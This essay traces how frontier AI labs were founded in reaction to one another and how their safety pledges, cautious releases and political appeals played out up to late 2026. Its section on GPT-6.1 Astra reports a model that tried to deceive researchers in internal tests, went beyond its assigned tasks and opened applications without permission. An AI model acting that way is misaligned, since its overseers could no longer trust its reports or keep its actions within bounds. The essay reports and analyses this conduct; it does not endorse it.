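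On the other hand, Anthropic had hoped that other labs and governments would follow its example, and to some extent they did. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that such frameworks became a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union. If pausing alone would make the world more dangerous, keeping the promise to pause just to be consistent would be a mistake. Anthropic would then deserve criticism mainly for promising too much in 2023.

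The change damaged trust in safety commitments, even if it was right. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider every lab's safety commitments worthless. Any future agreement among the labs to slow down would depend on such commitments.

The training delay that Anthropic announced in November 2026 shows that a company can hold back when no rule requires it to. But Amodei could also have decided against the delay without breaking a public promise.

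### Computing costs and control

A defender of the labs can explain many of these changes by the cost of computing. If OpenAI had kept relying on donations, it would probably have stopped competing and left AGI to Google, the outcome its founders had wanted to prevent. On this reading, OpenAI changed its structure so it could keep pursuing its mission, and the 2025 terms gave its safety committee stronger legal backing than any earlier document had.

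Critics say the labs have steadily weakened their original promise, setting limits on themselves when these were easy to keep and loosening several as they became harder to keep. They add that the people who made the changes tended to benefit from them.

The cost of computing explains well why OpenAI took investors' money, and fairly well why it removed the cap on their returns. It does not explain why Altman left the promise to assist a safer project out of his new principles, because that promise would require nothing of OpenAI until such a project was close to AGI. It is also not the main reason Anthropic gave for dropping its duty to pause. Both pledges were about what to do in a race, and both labs now face much stronger competition than when they made those pledges.

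OpenAI's first restructuring plan is the clearest evidence of erosion. The company proposed to remove the nonprofit from control and backed down only after two attorneys general intervened. If removing the nonprofit had been the only way to pay for its computers, keeping the nonprofit in control should have severely damaged the company. Yet by May 2026, according to Murray and Andhov, OpenAI was preparing to list its shares at a valuation of up to $1 trillion with the nonprofit still in control. Six months later, investors paid a record sum for Anthropic shares that gave them almost no say in how the company is run.

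## New labs founded in answer to earlier ones

Dario Amodei helped write the Charter in which OpenAI promised to stop competing with a safer project that came close to AGI first. He left to start a competitor less than three years after OpenAI published it. OpenAI's founders had themselves started the lab in 2015 to compete with Google, which they did not trust.

A lab that hires people because they worry about safety also gives them the skills, reputation and contacts to start another lab if the first disappoints them. Their complaints about the old lab can then become the new lab's reason to exist.

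### The factions inside OpenAI

Keach Hagey and Berber Jin of The Wall Street Journal interviewed current and former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic for a March 2026 history of the split, which To Vima republished. They trace the split to 2016 and the San Francisco group house that Amodei shared with his sister Daniela and Holden Karnofsky. Greg Brockman, a friend of Daniela's, argued there that the makers of AI had to tell all 300 million Americans what was coming. Amodei and Karnofsky doubted that broadcasting the most bullish views was wise, and Amodei preferred to tell the government first. Brockman later decided that this exchange illustrated a core difference between OpenAI and Anthropic.

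Amodei joined OpenAI in mid-2016. The next year Musk asked Brockman and Sutskever to list what every employee had contributed, and OpenAI then fired between 10% and 20% of its 60 staff, including a future co-founder of Anthropic. Amodei thought this was needlessly cruel. After Musk left in 2018, Amodei agreed to stay if Altman promised that Brockman and Sutskever would not be in charge. Altman promised, but Amodei soon learned that he had also told the two men they could fire him if he did a bad job.

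The next fight was over language models. Amodei, then research director, did not want Brockman involved in the project at all, and Daniela, who was leading it with the researcher Alec Radford, offered to step down rather than let him join. There were also quarrels about credit. Amodei was angry in 2018 when he learned that Brockman and Altman were going to meet Barack Obama without him. When Altman promoted Amodei in 2019, he promised him as much publicity as Brockman and Sutskever received. A few months later, Altman accused the Amodeis of encouraging colleagues to complain about him to the board. He named another executive as his source, and when she denied it in front of them, he denied having said so.

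Few of these quarrels were directly about safety. Alexander describes a pro-safety faction under Amodei that usually lost to Brockman's pro-business faction, but Amodei's side won the fight over language models and went on to produce GPT-3, the basis of OpenAI's first commercial product. The factions therefore did not divide neatly into safety and business. Still, someone who thinks AGI could decide humanity's future has good reason to care whether his boss tells the truth, so a quarrel about honesty can be partly about safety.

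### Page Hedley's coalition

Amodei at first hoped that labs would cooperate. In a 2017 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said he feared an arms race in which developers neglected safety, and wondered how to keep the peace once "a lot of organizations" were involved. Later that year he hired Page Hedley, the policy adviser who proposed a coalition of labs.

Under Hedley's plan, OpenAI, which was still a nonprofit, would first coordinate the other AI companies. The companies would then work with the US government toward something like an international regime for advanced AI.

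According to Hagey and Jin, the presentation gave Brockman the idea that OpenAI could raise money by selling AGI to governments. When Amodei asked which ones, Brockman suggested the nuclear powers on the United Nations Security Council, to avoid destabilizing the world order. Amodei thought selling AGI to Russia and China would be close to treason, and he considered quitting. OpenAI's staff discussed the idea briefly but did not pursue it.

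Hedley also remembers Brockman turning a plan to avoid a race into a question about money. Brockman's suggestion had some logic, since giving AGI to one nuclear power might alarm the others. But it would have given a dangerous technology to five governments with no agreement on how to use it safely.

Nobody knows whether Hedley's coalition could have worked. Having few leading labs in 2017 would have made it easier to bring them together, but their models were too weak to impress most governments. Amodei's September 2026 plan similarly starts with coordination among companies in democracies, then moves on to approaching authoritarian governments. By then OpenAI's former leaders had started at least four more labs that might have to agree: Anthropic, xAI, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines.

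*Page Hedley and Gad Weiss on OpenAI's Latest Corporate Governance Pivot* (Frazier, Rozenshtein and colleagues, 2025) introduces Hedley, who did not start a lab, as a co-author of *Not for Private Gain*, a letter that urged state attorneys general to stop OpenAI's restructuring.

### Why Anthropic's founders say they left

Toward the end of 2020, a group formed around Amodei to start a new company. Altman went to Amodei's house to ask him to stay. Amodei said he would have to report directly to the board and could not work with Brockman.

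In his last weeks at OpenAI, according to Hagey and Jin, Amodei wrote a long memo that divided AI companies into two types. A market company, such as OpenAI, expected that building and selling products would improve the world. A public-good company would do safety research and deal with the dangers and opportunities of AGI. He thought the ideal mix was 75% public good and 25% market. He then left with Daniela and nearly a dozen others. InterCapital lists their co-founders at Anthropic as Chris Olah, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Tom Brown.

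The memo is better evidence of Amodei's motives than most of what he has said since, because he wrote it before he had a company to promote. However, he may have hoped it would persuade colleagues to join him.

In public, both sides were polite at first. OpenAI announced in December 2020 that the group was planning a project that would probably "focus less on product development and more on research". In early interviews, Anthropic's founders described themselves as a small group who trusted one another and wanted to make a focused bet on research. Amodei told Fortune in 2023 that they had all believed that models would keep improving with more computing power and that making them larger would not by itself make them safe. NDTV also reports that he attributed the split to a difference of vision and cited his belief in scaling.

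In a 2024 podcast interview with Lex Fridman, Amodei denied that he had left OpenAI because of its deal with Microsoft, and pointed out that he had helped commercialize GPT-3. This conflicts with the common story that Anthropic's founders left because OpenAI had become too commercial, though they may have objected to how it was doing business.

Amodei's later explanations are more personal. In an interview covered by Fortune (2025), he said, without naming Altman, that a company's leaders had to be trustworthy. In *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), an interview with Bloomberg's Emily Chang, he said there had been disagreements about safety but "that alone is not sufficient to leave". He found it hard to stay because he felt that he couldn't trust people, that they were dishonest, and that their values "are not what they say they are". Business Today (2026) still summarized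 the interview as being about safety and governance concerns.

These explanations are compatible, and people who leave a company often say less at first than they think. The explanations also match what several former employees told Nolan. She reports that the group felt OpenAI's leaders didn't take safety seriously enough and didn't deserve to control such a powerful technology. Some of her sources also cited personal conflict between Altman and Amodei. But the public criticism became harsher as the two companies became closer rivals. Anthropic had no product in 2021, but by 2026 it was competing with OpenAI for customers and preparing to go public, and doubts about Altman's honesty could help it with both.

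OpenAI's leaders have their own version of the story. In Brockman's recollection of the group house, Anthropic's founders come across as wanting to decide what the public could know. In February 2026, after Anthropic mocked OpenAI's plan to put advertisements in ChatGPT, Altman called Anthropic's advertisements dishonest and accused the company of wanting to control what people do with AI. OpenAI's founders had earlier worried about Hassabis, and then Musk, for much the same reason.

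A departure can also make the old lab less careful, by removing the people most likely to object. In the earlier invented example, a newcomer's entry lowers the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 17% if nobody rushes. Suppose the newcomer's founders come from the leading lab, and losing them raises the leader's own risk from 20% to 22%. The overall risk is then 0.7 × 22% + 0.3 × 10% = 18.4%, so the benefit of entry falls from 3 points to 1.6. However, staff who can no longer influence their employer may not reduce its risk much by staying.

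### Anthropic as the lab to criticize

Anthropic now uses the contrast with OpenAI to sell its products. Hagey and Jin report that people inside the company describe its brand strategy as being the "healthy alternative", and that Amodei has compared OpenAI and other rivals to tobacco companies that knowingly sell something harmful. According to Fortune, a spokesperson has said that Amodei never claimed "only Anthropic" could build safe and powerful AI. The two positions don't quite conflict, since Anthropic could be a healthier choice without being the only healthy one.

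Anthropic's legal purpose has changed little since the company was founded. Willison (2026) found that its 2021 certificate of incorporation referred to the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", while later versions refer to humanity's long-term benefit. Neither version specifies how much of the company's effort should go to safety research, which Amodei's memo put at 75%. Anthropic reported revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026, so the commercial part of its work has clearly become very large, though revenue doesn't show what share of the work is for the public good.

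Nolan reports that Anthropic, which began as a small group of researchers, now has more than 5,000 employees and has sometimes struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture. Some former allies have broken with it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told her that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is "the most likely company to get everyone killed". On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems on their own. Jacob Coxon, who had resigned in September, spoke to them.

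The day before, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, had published the "MisAnthropic Statement". Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, reports that the center accuses Anthropic of warning about recursive self-improvement while offering it to investors as an advantage, dropping its promise to pause, and lobbying to weaken safety bills. In the statement, the center also accuses the company of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff.

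Signatories included the Turing Award winner Judea Pearl, the Nobel economist Oliver Hart and Max Tegmark, but also Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible and presumably doesn't think Anthropic is moving too quickly. People could sign because they feared an accident or because they disliked one company having so much power. Some of those involved had ties to a competitor, xAI. Igor Babuschkin, who signed, co-founded it, and Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, became an adviser to it in 2023. Those ties don't make the charges false, and anyone can check most of them against Anthropic's own documents.

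Anthropic told Nolan that it had sought to create a "race to the top" on safety and remained true to its vision. It has made some sacrifices for safety. In 2022, Amodei held Claude back and let OpenAI go first. He later said, "I suspect it was the right thing to do", according to Singh. His critics now mostly object to the race that followed, which Anthropic has joined and in some respects leads.

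### xAI

Musk registered xAI in Nevada on March 9, 2023. Within two weeks he had signed an open letter asking every lab to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In July he said that he would pause advanced AI if he could, but that this did not seem realistic. It is consistent to want every lab to stop and still compete if they won't, and this is the usual argument for starting a new lab. But a pause would also have given xAI, which had no model, time to catch up.

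Musk presented xAI as an answer to OpenAI, which he said had become a closed, profit-seeking company under Microsoft's influence. He also said OpenAI was training its models to be politically correct, which he considered teaching them to lie. In April he proposed "TruthGPT", an AI that would try to understand the universe. He argued that it would be unlikely to destroy people because they are an interesting part of the universe.

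This argument assumes that engineers can make an AI care about truth, but reliably giving an AI any particular goal is the main problem in alignment. It also assumes that an AI would treat interesting things well, yet biologists find mice interesting and experiment on them. A curious superintelligence might keep a few people for study, or decide that it could learn more by using the Earth's resources for something else. Honesty is a good property in an AI, but it would not by itself prevent the AI from doing great harm.

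xAI's product, the chatbot Grok, has not been a good advertisement for truth-seeking either. In May 2025 it began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, which xAI blamed on an unauthorized change to its instructions. In July it praised Hitler, after xAI had told it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. xAI apologized and released Grok 4 the same week, without the safety report that other frontier labs usually publish. Users found that Grok 4 sometimes looked up Musk's own opinions before answering questions on controversial subjects. What Grok treated as true evidently depended a good deal on who wrote its instructions.

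xAI began as a benefit corporation, with a legal duty to consider the public, but had given up that status by May 2024, while Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its mission. xAI published a draft safety framework in February 2025, then missed its deadline for a final version. In the winter of 2025–26, users got Grok to make sexualized pictures of real people, including children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualized images in 11 days. Regulators in Britain and the European Union opened investigations.

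SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO*. Most of Musk's co-founders had left by that spring. Musk had started xAI because he didn't trust the other labs. But in May Fortune reported that he was taking $4 billion to rent Anthropic the data centers it needed to go faster, three months after he had called the company "evil".

### Safe Superintelligence

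Ilya Sutskever thought products distracted a lab from safety, so Safe Superintelligence planned to sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. He and his co-founders did not criticize OpenAI by name when they launched the company in June 2024, but they promised freedom from "product cycles" a month after Jan Leike complained about OpenAI's shiny products.

Safe Superintelligence's founders also planned to advance capabilities "as fast as possible" while keeping safety ahead. A company without customers can avoid commercial pressure to release products quickly, but if another lab seemed close to superintelligence, its investors and staff might well want to hurry. Outsiders also had very little to judge Safe Superintelligence by, because it had no product they could test.

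Daniel Gross, its first chief executive, left for Meta in the summer of 2025, and Sutskever took over. That November he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he now put more weight on releasing AI gradually and letting the world see it in advance. The change is sensible because people find faults in technology by using it, and it would be better to find serious ones before the technology is superintelligent. But it weakens the company's original rationale, that building everything in private would be safer.

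By then the company had released nothing. SmarterX reports that Sutskever, Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed the July 2026 letter calling for tools to pace automated AI research. Sutskever was evidently still worried about how fast other companies were moving, even though his own avoided commercial pressure.

### LawZero and the pattern so far

In June 2025, the Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio launched LawZero, a nonprofit AI safety lab in Montreal, with about $30 million from donors, including Tallinn. Bengio objected to the whole industry's effort to build agents, AI systems that pursue goals by taking actions. He proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict but have no goals of its own. Before a company's agent acted, the system would estimate the probability that the action would cause harm, and block it if the probability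 was too high.

Unlike the earlier labs' plans, LawZero's does not depend on building the most powerful agent. But its system would still have to understand agents that might be cleverer than it is, and companies would have to agree to use it.

| Lab | Founded | Defined itself against | Safety claim | How the claim stood in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2015 | Google and DeepMind | A nonprofit would stop one company from controlling AGI | The nonprofit controls a business that no longer caps investors' returns |
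| Anthropic | 2021 | OpenAI | More trustworthy people would study safety at the frontier and set an example | Still a large safety researcher, but without its pledge to pause and with former allies calling it unsafe |
| xAI | 2023 | OpenAI and Google | A truth-seeking AI would have no wish to destroy people | Part of SpaceX, after repeated failures by Grok |
| Safe Superintelligence | 2024 | Labs that sell products | One product and no commercial pressure would keep safety ahead | Its founder now favors gradual release and a tool for pacing the industry |
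| LawZero | 2025 | All labs building AI agents | An AI without goals could check other companies' agents | Unproven |

Founders have usually blamed the previous lab's owners, leaders or business model, and changed that feature in their own lab. OpenAI started without shareholders, Anthropic with different leaders, and Safe Superintelligence without products. None of these changes reduced the number of competitors or made the labs sound very different, although the labs had strong commercial reasons to distinguish themselves. Barkett attributes the similarities between Altman's and Amodei's 2024 essays more to their companies' position in the industry than to the two men's personalities.

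### Leaving without founding a competitor

Paul Christiano, who had worked on safety with Amodei at OpenAI, left in January 2021, around the same time as Anthropic's founders, and started a nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center. A team there began testing whether frontier models could do dangerous things such as copy themselves to other computers, and later became the independent organization METR. Christiano was about as worried as the people who founded companies. According to Alexander, he later put the chance of doom soon after AI reaches human level at "50/50".

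Christiano has since worked for the US government's AI safety institute, served as one of Anthropic's first trustees and joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit. His career suggests that a person can influence frontier AI companies without building frontier models. But he had unusual expertise, and his evaluators could test unreleased models only because the labs let them.

Kokotajlo also left OpenAI for nonprofit work, and founded the AI Futures Project. In August 2024 he told Fortune (2024) that only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had been working on AGI safety at OpenAI remained. He did not think they had coordinated their departures, and said people were "sort of individually giving up". If his count is right, OpenAI lost nearly half of these staff in a few months, and most of those who left did not start a rival lab.

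Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for AGI, resigned that October. Fortune (2024) quotes his argument that AI companies cut corners partly because they struggle to make credible safety promises or verify one another's. He wrote in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* that working at OpenAI affected how people perceived his statements, and that policy debates needed more voices independent of the industry. In January 2026 he launched an institute to promote outside audits of frontier labs. Adler co-founded Guidelight AI Standards, which sets safety benchmarks for AI companies.

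Founding a nonprofit adds no competitor to the race and leaves the founder freer to criticize, but it brings in much less money. Bengio's $30 million was an impressive start for a research nonprofit, but Anthropic raised four times as much in its first round, when it also had no product.

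## Product announcements that stress danger

Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark helped write OpenAI's announcement that it would not release its best language model because people might misuse it. They later left to found Anthropic, which withheld one of its own models from the public for a similar reason seven years after the announcement.

Withholding a dangerous model is an obvious precaution, but it can also be good advertising, because the abilities that make a model dangerous are often the ones customers will pay for. A model that can break into a bank's computers can also help the bank find its security flaws before attackers do. Outsiders also can't show that the model is weaker than the company implies until they can try it.

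Three questions help to tell a precaution from an advertisement:

1. Did anyone outside the company confirm the danger?
2. What did holding back cost the company?
3. If the company went ahead later, had it added safeguards, or learned that the danger was smaller than it had feared?

Outside confirmation that a model is dangerous can't by itself settle whether a lab withheld it out of caution or for publicity, since it also confirms that the model is capable. The cost of withholding the model is better evidence. For example, if withholding cost nothing, a cautious lab might withhold a powerful model 80% of the time and a lab seeking publicity 40% of the time. Someone who had thought the two motives equally likely should then put the chance of caution at 67% after seeing a lab withhold a model. If withholding is expensive, the figures might be 70% and 5%, which would raise the chance of caution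 to 93%.

### GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on February 14, 2019. The model had 1.5 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, and had learned to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. It could continue an opening sentence coherently for a page or more, though it sometimes described fires burning under water. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), getting a good sample took a few tries, and even on familiar subjects such as Brexit, only about half the results were reasonable.

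OpenAI feared that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others, and mass-produce abuse, spam and phishing messages. These were ordinary harms, far from the existential risk that had worried its founders. OpenAI published a paper and a much smaller model, but withheld the full model, training code and dataset.

In the announcement, OpenAI called this decision an experiment, wrote that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today", and admitted that other researchers could reproduce the work. OpenAI hoped to give the field more time to discuss what to publish. It ended the post by telling readers who were excited about such models that it was hiring.

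The press described the danger more strongly than OpenAI had. OpenAI had emailed selected journalists under embargo, so their stories appeared together. Wired's headline, according to Zeus News, was "The AI Text Generator That's Too Dangerous to Make Public", and most other outlets ran some version of the story. OpenAI's representatives later explained that they did not know GPT-2 to be dangerous but were not sure it was safe, and that they worried more about text generators in general. The Next Web still blamed OpenAI for some of the confusion, because the company had combined news of one model with a discussion of publication ethics in the same email.

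Axios' *Keeping AI away from the bad guys* called OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2 the first known case of a major research group citing safety to keep AI work secret. Many language researchers were hostile to the decision. A day after the announcement, Jeremy Howard's *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) summarized their complaints that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was withholding it only to get attention. VentureBeat reported that François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, called the decision a fear-mongering publicity stunt. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, joked that every new human could also spread fake news and asked whether people should stop making babies.

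Matt Gardner, a language researcher, complained that journalists had seen the full GPT-2 model before the announcement, but no researcher he knew of had. If OpenAI mainly wanted to know how dangerous the model was, he argued, it should have gone to researchers first.

Others argued that secrecy would leave the public less safe. The Gradient's *OpenAI*, an essay asking the lab to publish the model, compared GPT-2 to Photoshop. It argued that doctored photographs helped Stalin because people trusted photographs, but do less harm now because everyone knows they are easy to make. The comparison supports telling the public about GPT-2, which OpenAI had done very effectively, more than it supports releasing the model.

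### From February to November 2019

In May OpenAI adopted a "staged release", publishing larger versions one at a time and watching for misuse in between.

| Month | Parameters | Share of full size | What OpenAI reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | Fear of malicious use |
| May | 355 million | 23% | Many others could already train a model this capable |
| August | 774 million | 50% | More than five groups had replicated GPT-2 |
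| November | 1.5 billion | 100% | "No strong evidence of misuse" |

Some developers of similar systems were also cautious. Hugging Face and a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington held back their largest models. *Addendum* describes a 1.5-billion-parameter model that one person trained alone and decided not to publish. But in August two graduate students at Brown University released their own copy of the full GPT-2, so OpenAI's secrecy had delayed public access to a model of that size by about six months. Nvidia had by then trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters.

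Meanwhile, OpenAI gave the full GPT-2 model to research partners. In one Cornell survey, 72% of readers found GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles, although a person had picked the better GPT-2 samples. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could retrain the model to write propaganda for white supremacists, jihadists, Marxists or anarchists. OpenAI found people discussing GPT-2's use for spam and phishing but no actual cases, and acknowledged that it could not see every threat.

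*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's technical report, lists this lack of misuse among the reasons for publishing the larger models. Another reason was that readers gave the full model's text an average credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 for the version already public. The previous increase, from the May model to the August one, had been more than three times as large. The small difference was a fair argument for the final release, but comparing each model only with the one before it could justify almost any release if the steps were small enough.

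OpenAI also released a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's output, but most of the posts it flagged could still be human-written. If 10,000 of a million online posts came from GPT-2, and the detector was also wrong about 5% of human posts, it would catch 9,500 GPT-2 posts and wrongly flag 49,500 human ones. About five in six flagged posts would then be false positives. OpenAI had estimated in August that a useful system might need to be at least 99.9% accurate, and it admitted in November that its detector was not good enough to use alone.

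Outsiders had confirmed that GPT-2 could do what OpenAI feared, but OpenAI had not found anyone using it that way. OpenAI released the full model with only weak safeguards. The weak safeguards count less against OpenAI than they might, because it had said it was waiting in order to learn, and it had learned that the danger was modest and that others had equally large models.

OpenAI lost some goodwill among researchers over the delay but almost no money, since it had no product to sell. The delay also made the lab much better known, as MIT Technology Review noted that August. When OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in 2020, it kept the model on its own computers and charged for access. This let it cut off people who misused the model and also created a business, so keeping a model's parameters secret for safety now required little financial sacrifice.

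Some evidence suggests that the concern was real inside the company. Alexander describes Amodei as anxious "to the point of paranoia" and constantly telling colleagues that their work was too dangerous to release. Arguing with colleagues would not have brought the company publicity. On balance, OpenAI's caution over GPT-2 seems sincere, though the danger turned out to be small and the way the model was launched was good for publicity.

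### Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not offer the model to the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic first gave access to companies including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to about 40 other organizations responsible for important software, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had similar tools. OpenAI, by contrast, had first shown GPT-2 to journalists.

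Mozilla said that one new version of its Firefox browser fixed 271 vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had found. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested the model on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of ten attempts, and no earlier model had completed it. The institute cautioned that the simulated network had no defenders, so the test did not show that the model could break into a well-protected company.

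The security firm AISLE gave small, cheap models the pieces of code that contained some of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, and the models often spotted them too. This suggests that Mythos Preview was less unusual than the announcement implied, although finding the right few lines in a huge program is a large part of the work.

A later result was harder to dismiss. In July, Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that Mythos Preview and one researcher had found an attack that effectively halved the key strength of HAWK, a proposed US standard for digital signatures. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com. They had good reason to dispute the result if it was wrong, and experts had examined the scheme for two years without finding the weakness.

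The danger was real, and Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* cites Mythos Preview as proof of it. But each of these findings was also good advertising for the model, because a bank that read about the Firefox findings would want to use the model as well as fear it.

An outsider can't say how much revenue Anthropic lost without knowing how much computing power it had to spare. Anthropic gave up sales to the general public, but a large new model is expensive to run, and a company short of computing power might have limited access anyway. The organizations that got access were also customers Anthropic would want.

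Anthropic's plan for wider release supports the precautionary reading. The company said it would test new safeguards on a less capable model before offering models like Mythos Preview broadly. In November, Amodei said it had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. The danger is better confirmed for Mythos Preview than in the other cases, and restricting the model was a sensible response, though it would probably have made sense as marketing too.

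### GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The Wall Street Journal reported on September 28 that the model had tried to deceive researchers in internal tests and had gone beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI confirmed the same day that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026).

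This kind of disclosure is poor advertising because, while a bank may want a model that is dangerously good at finding security flaws, nobody wants an assistant that lies about its work or opens applications without permission. The companies most likely to pay for a model that can work alone have the most reason to care whether it obeys instructions. OpenAI may have gained a reputation for honesty by admitting the problem, but it also reminded customers that its other models might have milder versions of the same fault.

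By cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI lost the sales it would have made from a better product. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) says the model was expected to be much better at handling tasks without human help. However, OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more models, Sol and Luna, the week before, so it still had new products to sell while it worked on a replacement.

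The evidence of danger came from OpenAI's own tests, which outsiders could not repeat because the model was unreleased. This limitation matters less here than it did with GPT-2, because a company has little reason to invent a defect in its own product. In November OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, instead of the one it had rejected, and said its stricter requirements were slowing releases.

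OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is difficult to explain as publicity, although the company set the standard itself and decided which models met it. The decision looks like both a safety measure and ordinary quality control, since a model that ignores its instructions is less safe and less useful.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

On November 30, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge collection of data. Amodei wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the parameters that a thief could copy and use to run the model.

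He said no incident had prompted the delay, so outsiders had no particular danger to confirm. In a comment on the forum post by StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, one reader asked whether the delay might be "safety-washing", suggesting that Anthropic could have just finished pretraining other models and planned to spend the next weeks refining them anyway. Another replied that if the delay were a cover for racing ahead, someone inside the company would reveal it. Outside evaluators working at Anthropic may also be able to check what it had scheduled for November, and as a listed company it risks lawsuits if it misleads shareholders.

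Anthropic also moved over 100 technical employees from making models more capable to projects such as alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). They are about 2% of the company's staff, but probably a much larger share of the people who improve its models. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

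Investors did not seem to mind Anthropic's training delay. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the company's shares rose 15.9% that day. 金融界's *美股异动｜Anthropic大涨近9% 重回100美元/股上方* (2026), a Chinese market report, linked the rise to rumors of strong revenue, so the delay should not get the credit. But good revenue news would probably have had less effect if shareholders had expected the delay to do serious harm.

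A few weeks earlier, the evaluator METR had estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. At that rate, the company would make about 1.8 times the previous year's progress even if it made none for six weeks. Progress did not stop, because smaller-scale research continues, which helps explain why the AI Futures Project estimated the effect at only two to three days. Lifland thinks this is slightly too low.

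Amodei's other new promise got less attention but might matter more. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that after training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research on making future models more capable. Lifland and his colleagues estimate that keeping this promise throughout a period of AI rapidly improving AI would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

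In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) finds the slowdown Amodei offers hopelessly inadequate. He compares the AI race to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's offer to slowing down to 85 km/h.

Anthropic's delay looks like a real but small precaution that headlines made sound larger. It probably helped the company's reputation, but good publicity alone would hardly have required moving 100 engineers. Mowshowitz's judgment of Anthropic's wider record is similarly mixed. He says the company sometimes, but not always, does the right thing when doing so hurts it in the near term.

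After Anthropic's earlier temporary changes of pace, Steven Adler told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc slowdowns. He also wanted companies to use the extra time to put serious controls in place. Amodei has said Anthropic will keep delaying pretraining if it is not satisfied by January. If pretraining begins then, Anthropic could help outsiders judge the delay by publishing which security and alignment problems it fixed, in enough detail for its evaluators to dispute its claims.

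## How company warnings entered politics

Adler wanted labs to pace themselves in ways that outsiders could verify. A company can't do much of this alone, because it can drop a voluntary rule whenever it likes and has no power over its competitors. Since 2023, the leaders of several frontier labs have taken their warnings to governments, so the reasons they gave for founding their companies have become arguments about how the law should treat the whole industry.

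### Four appeals in 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4 on March 14, 2023. Eight days later the Future of Life Institute, which had organized the Puerto Rico conference, published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted labs to use the time to write shared safety rules that outside experts would audit, and governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused. They also called for new regulators and for legal liability when AI causes harm. More than 30,000 people signed the letter, according to *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024).

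No frontier lab paused. Altman said in April that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed, but added that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not be for some time. Yudkowsky declined to sign because he thought six months was far too short, and argued in *Time* for an indefinite worldwide halt.

On May 16, Altman told a Senate subcommittee that if the technology went wrong, "it can go quite wrong". He proposed a federal agency that would license AI models above some level of capability and could revoke those licenses. He also wanted independent audits and safety standards, including tests of whether a model could copy itself out of its developer's control. He said the rules should not burden small companies or open-source projects. Senator Dick Durbin said he could not recall large companies ever coming to the Senate and pleading for regulation. That September,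 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a similar licensing plan, but Congress never passed it.

Two weeks after the hearing, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published a 22-word statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei all signed. The statement proposed no policy, which made it easy to sign, but it let politicians treat extinction from AI as a respectable subject.

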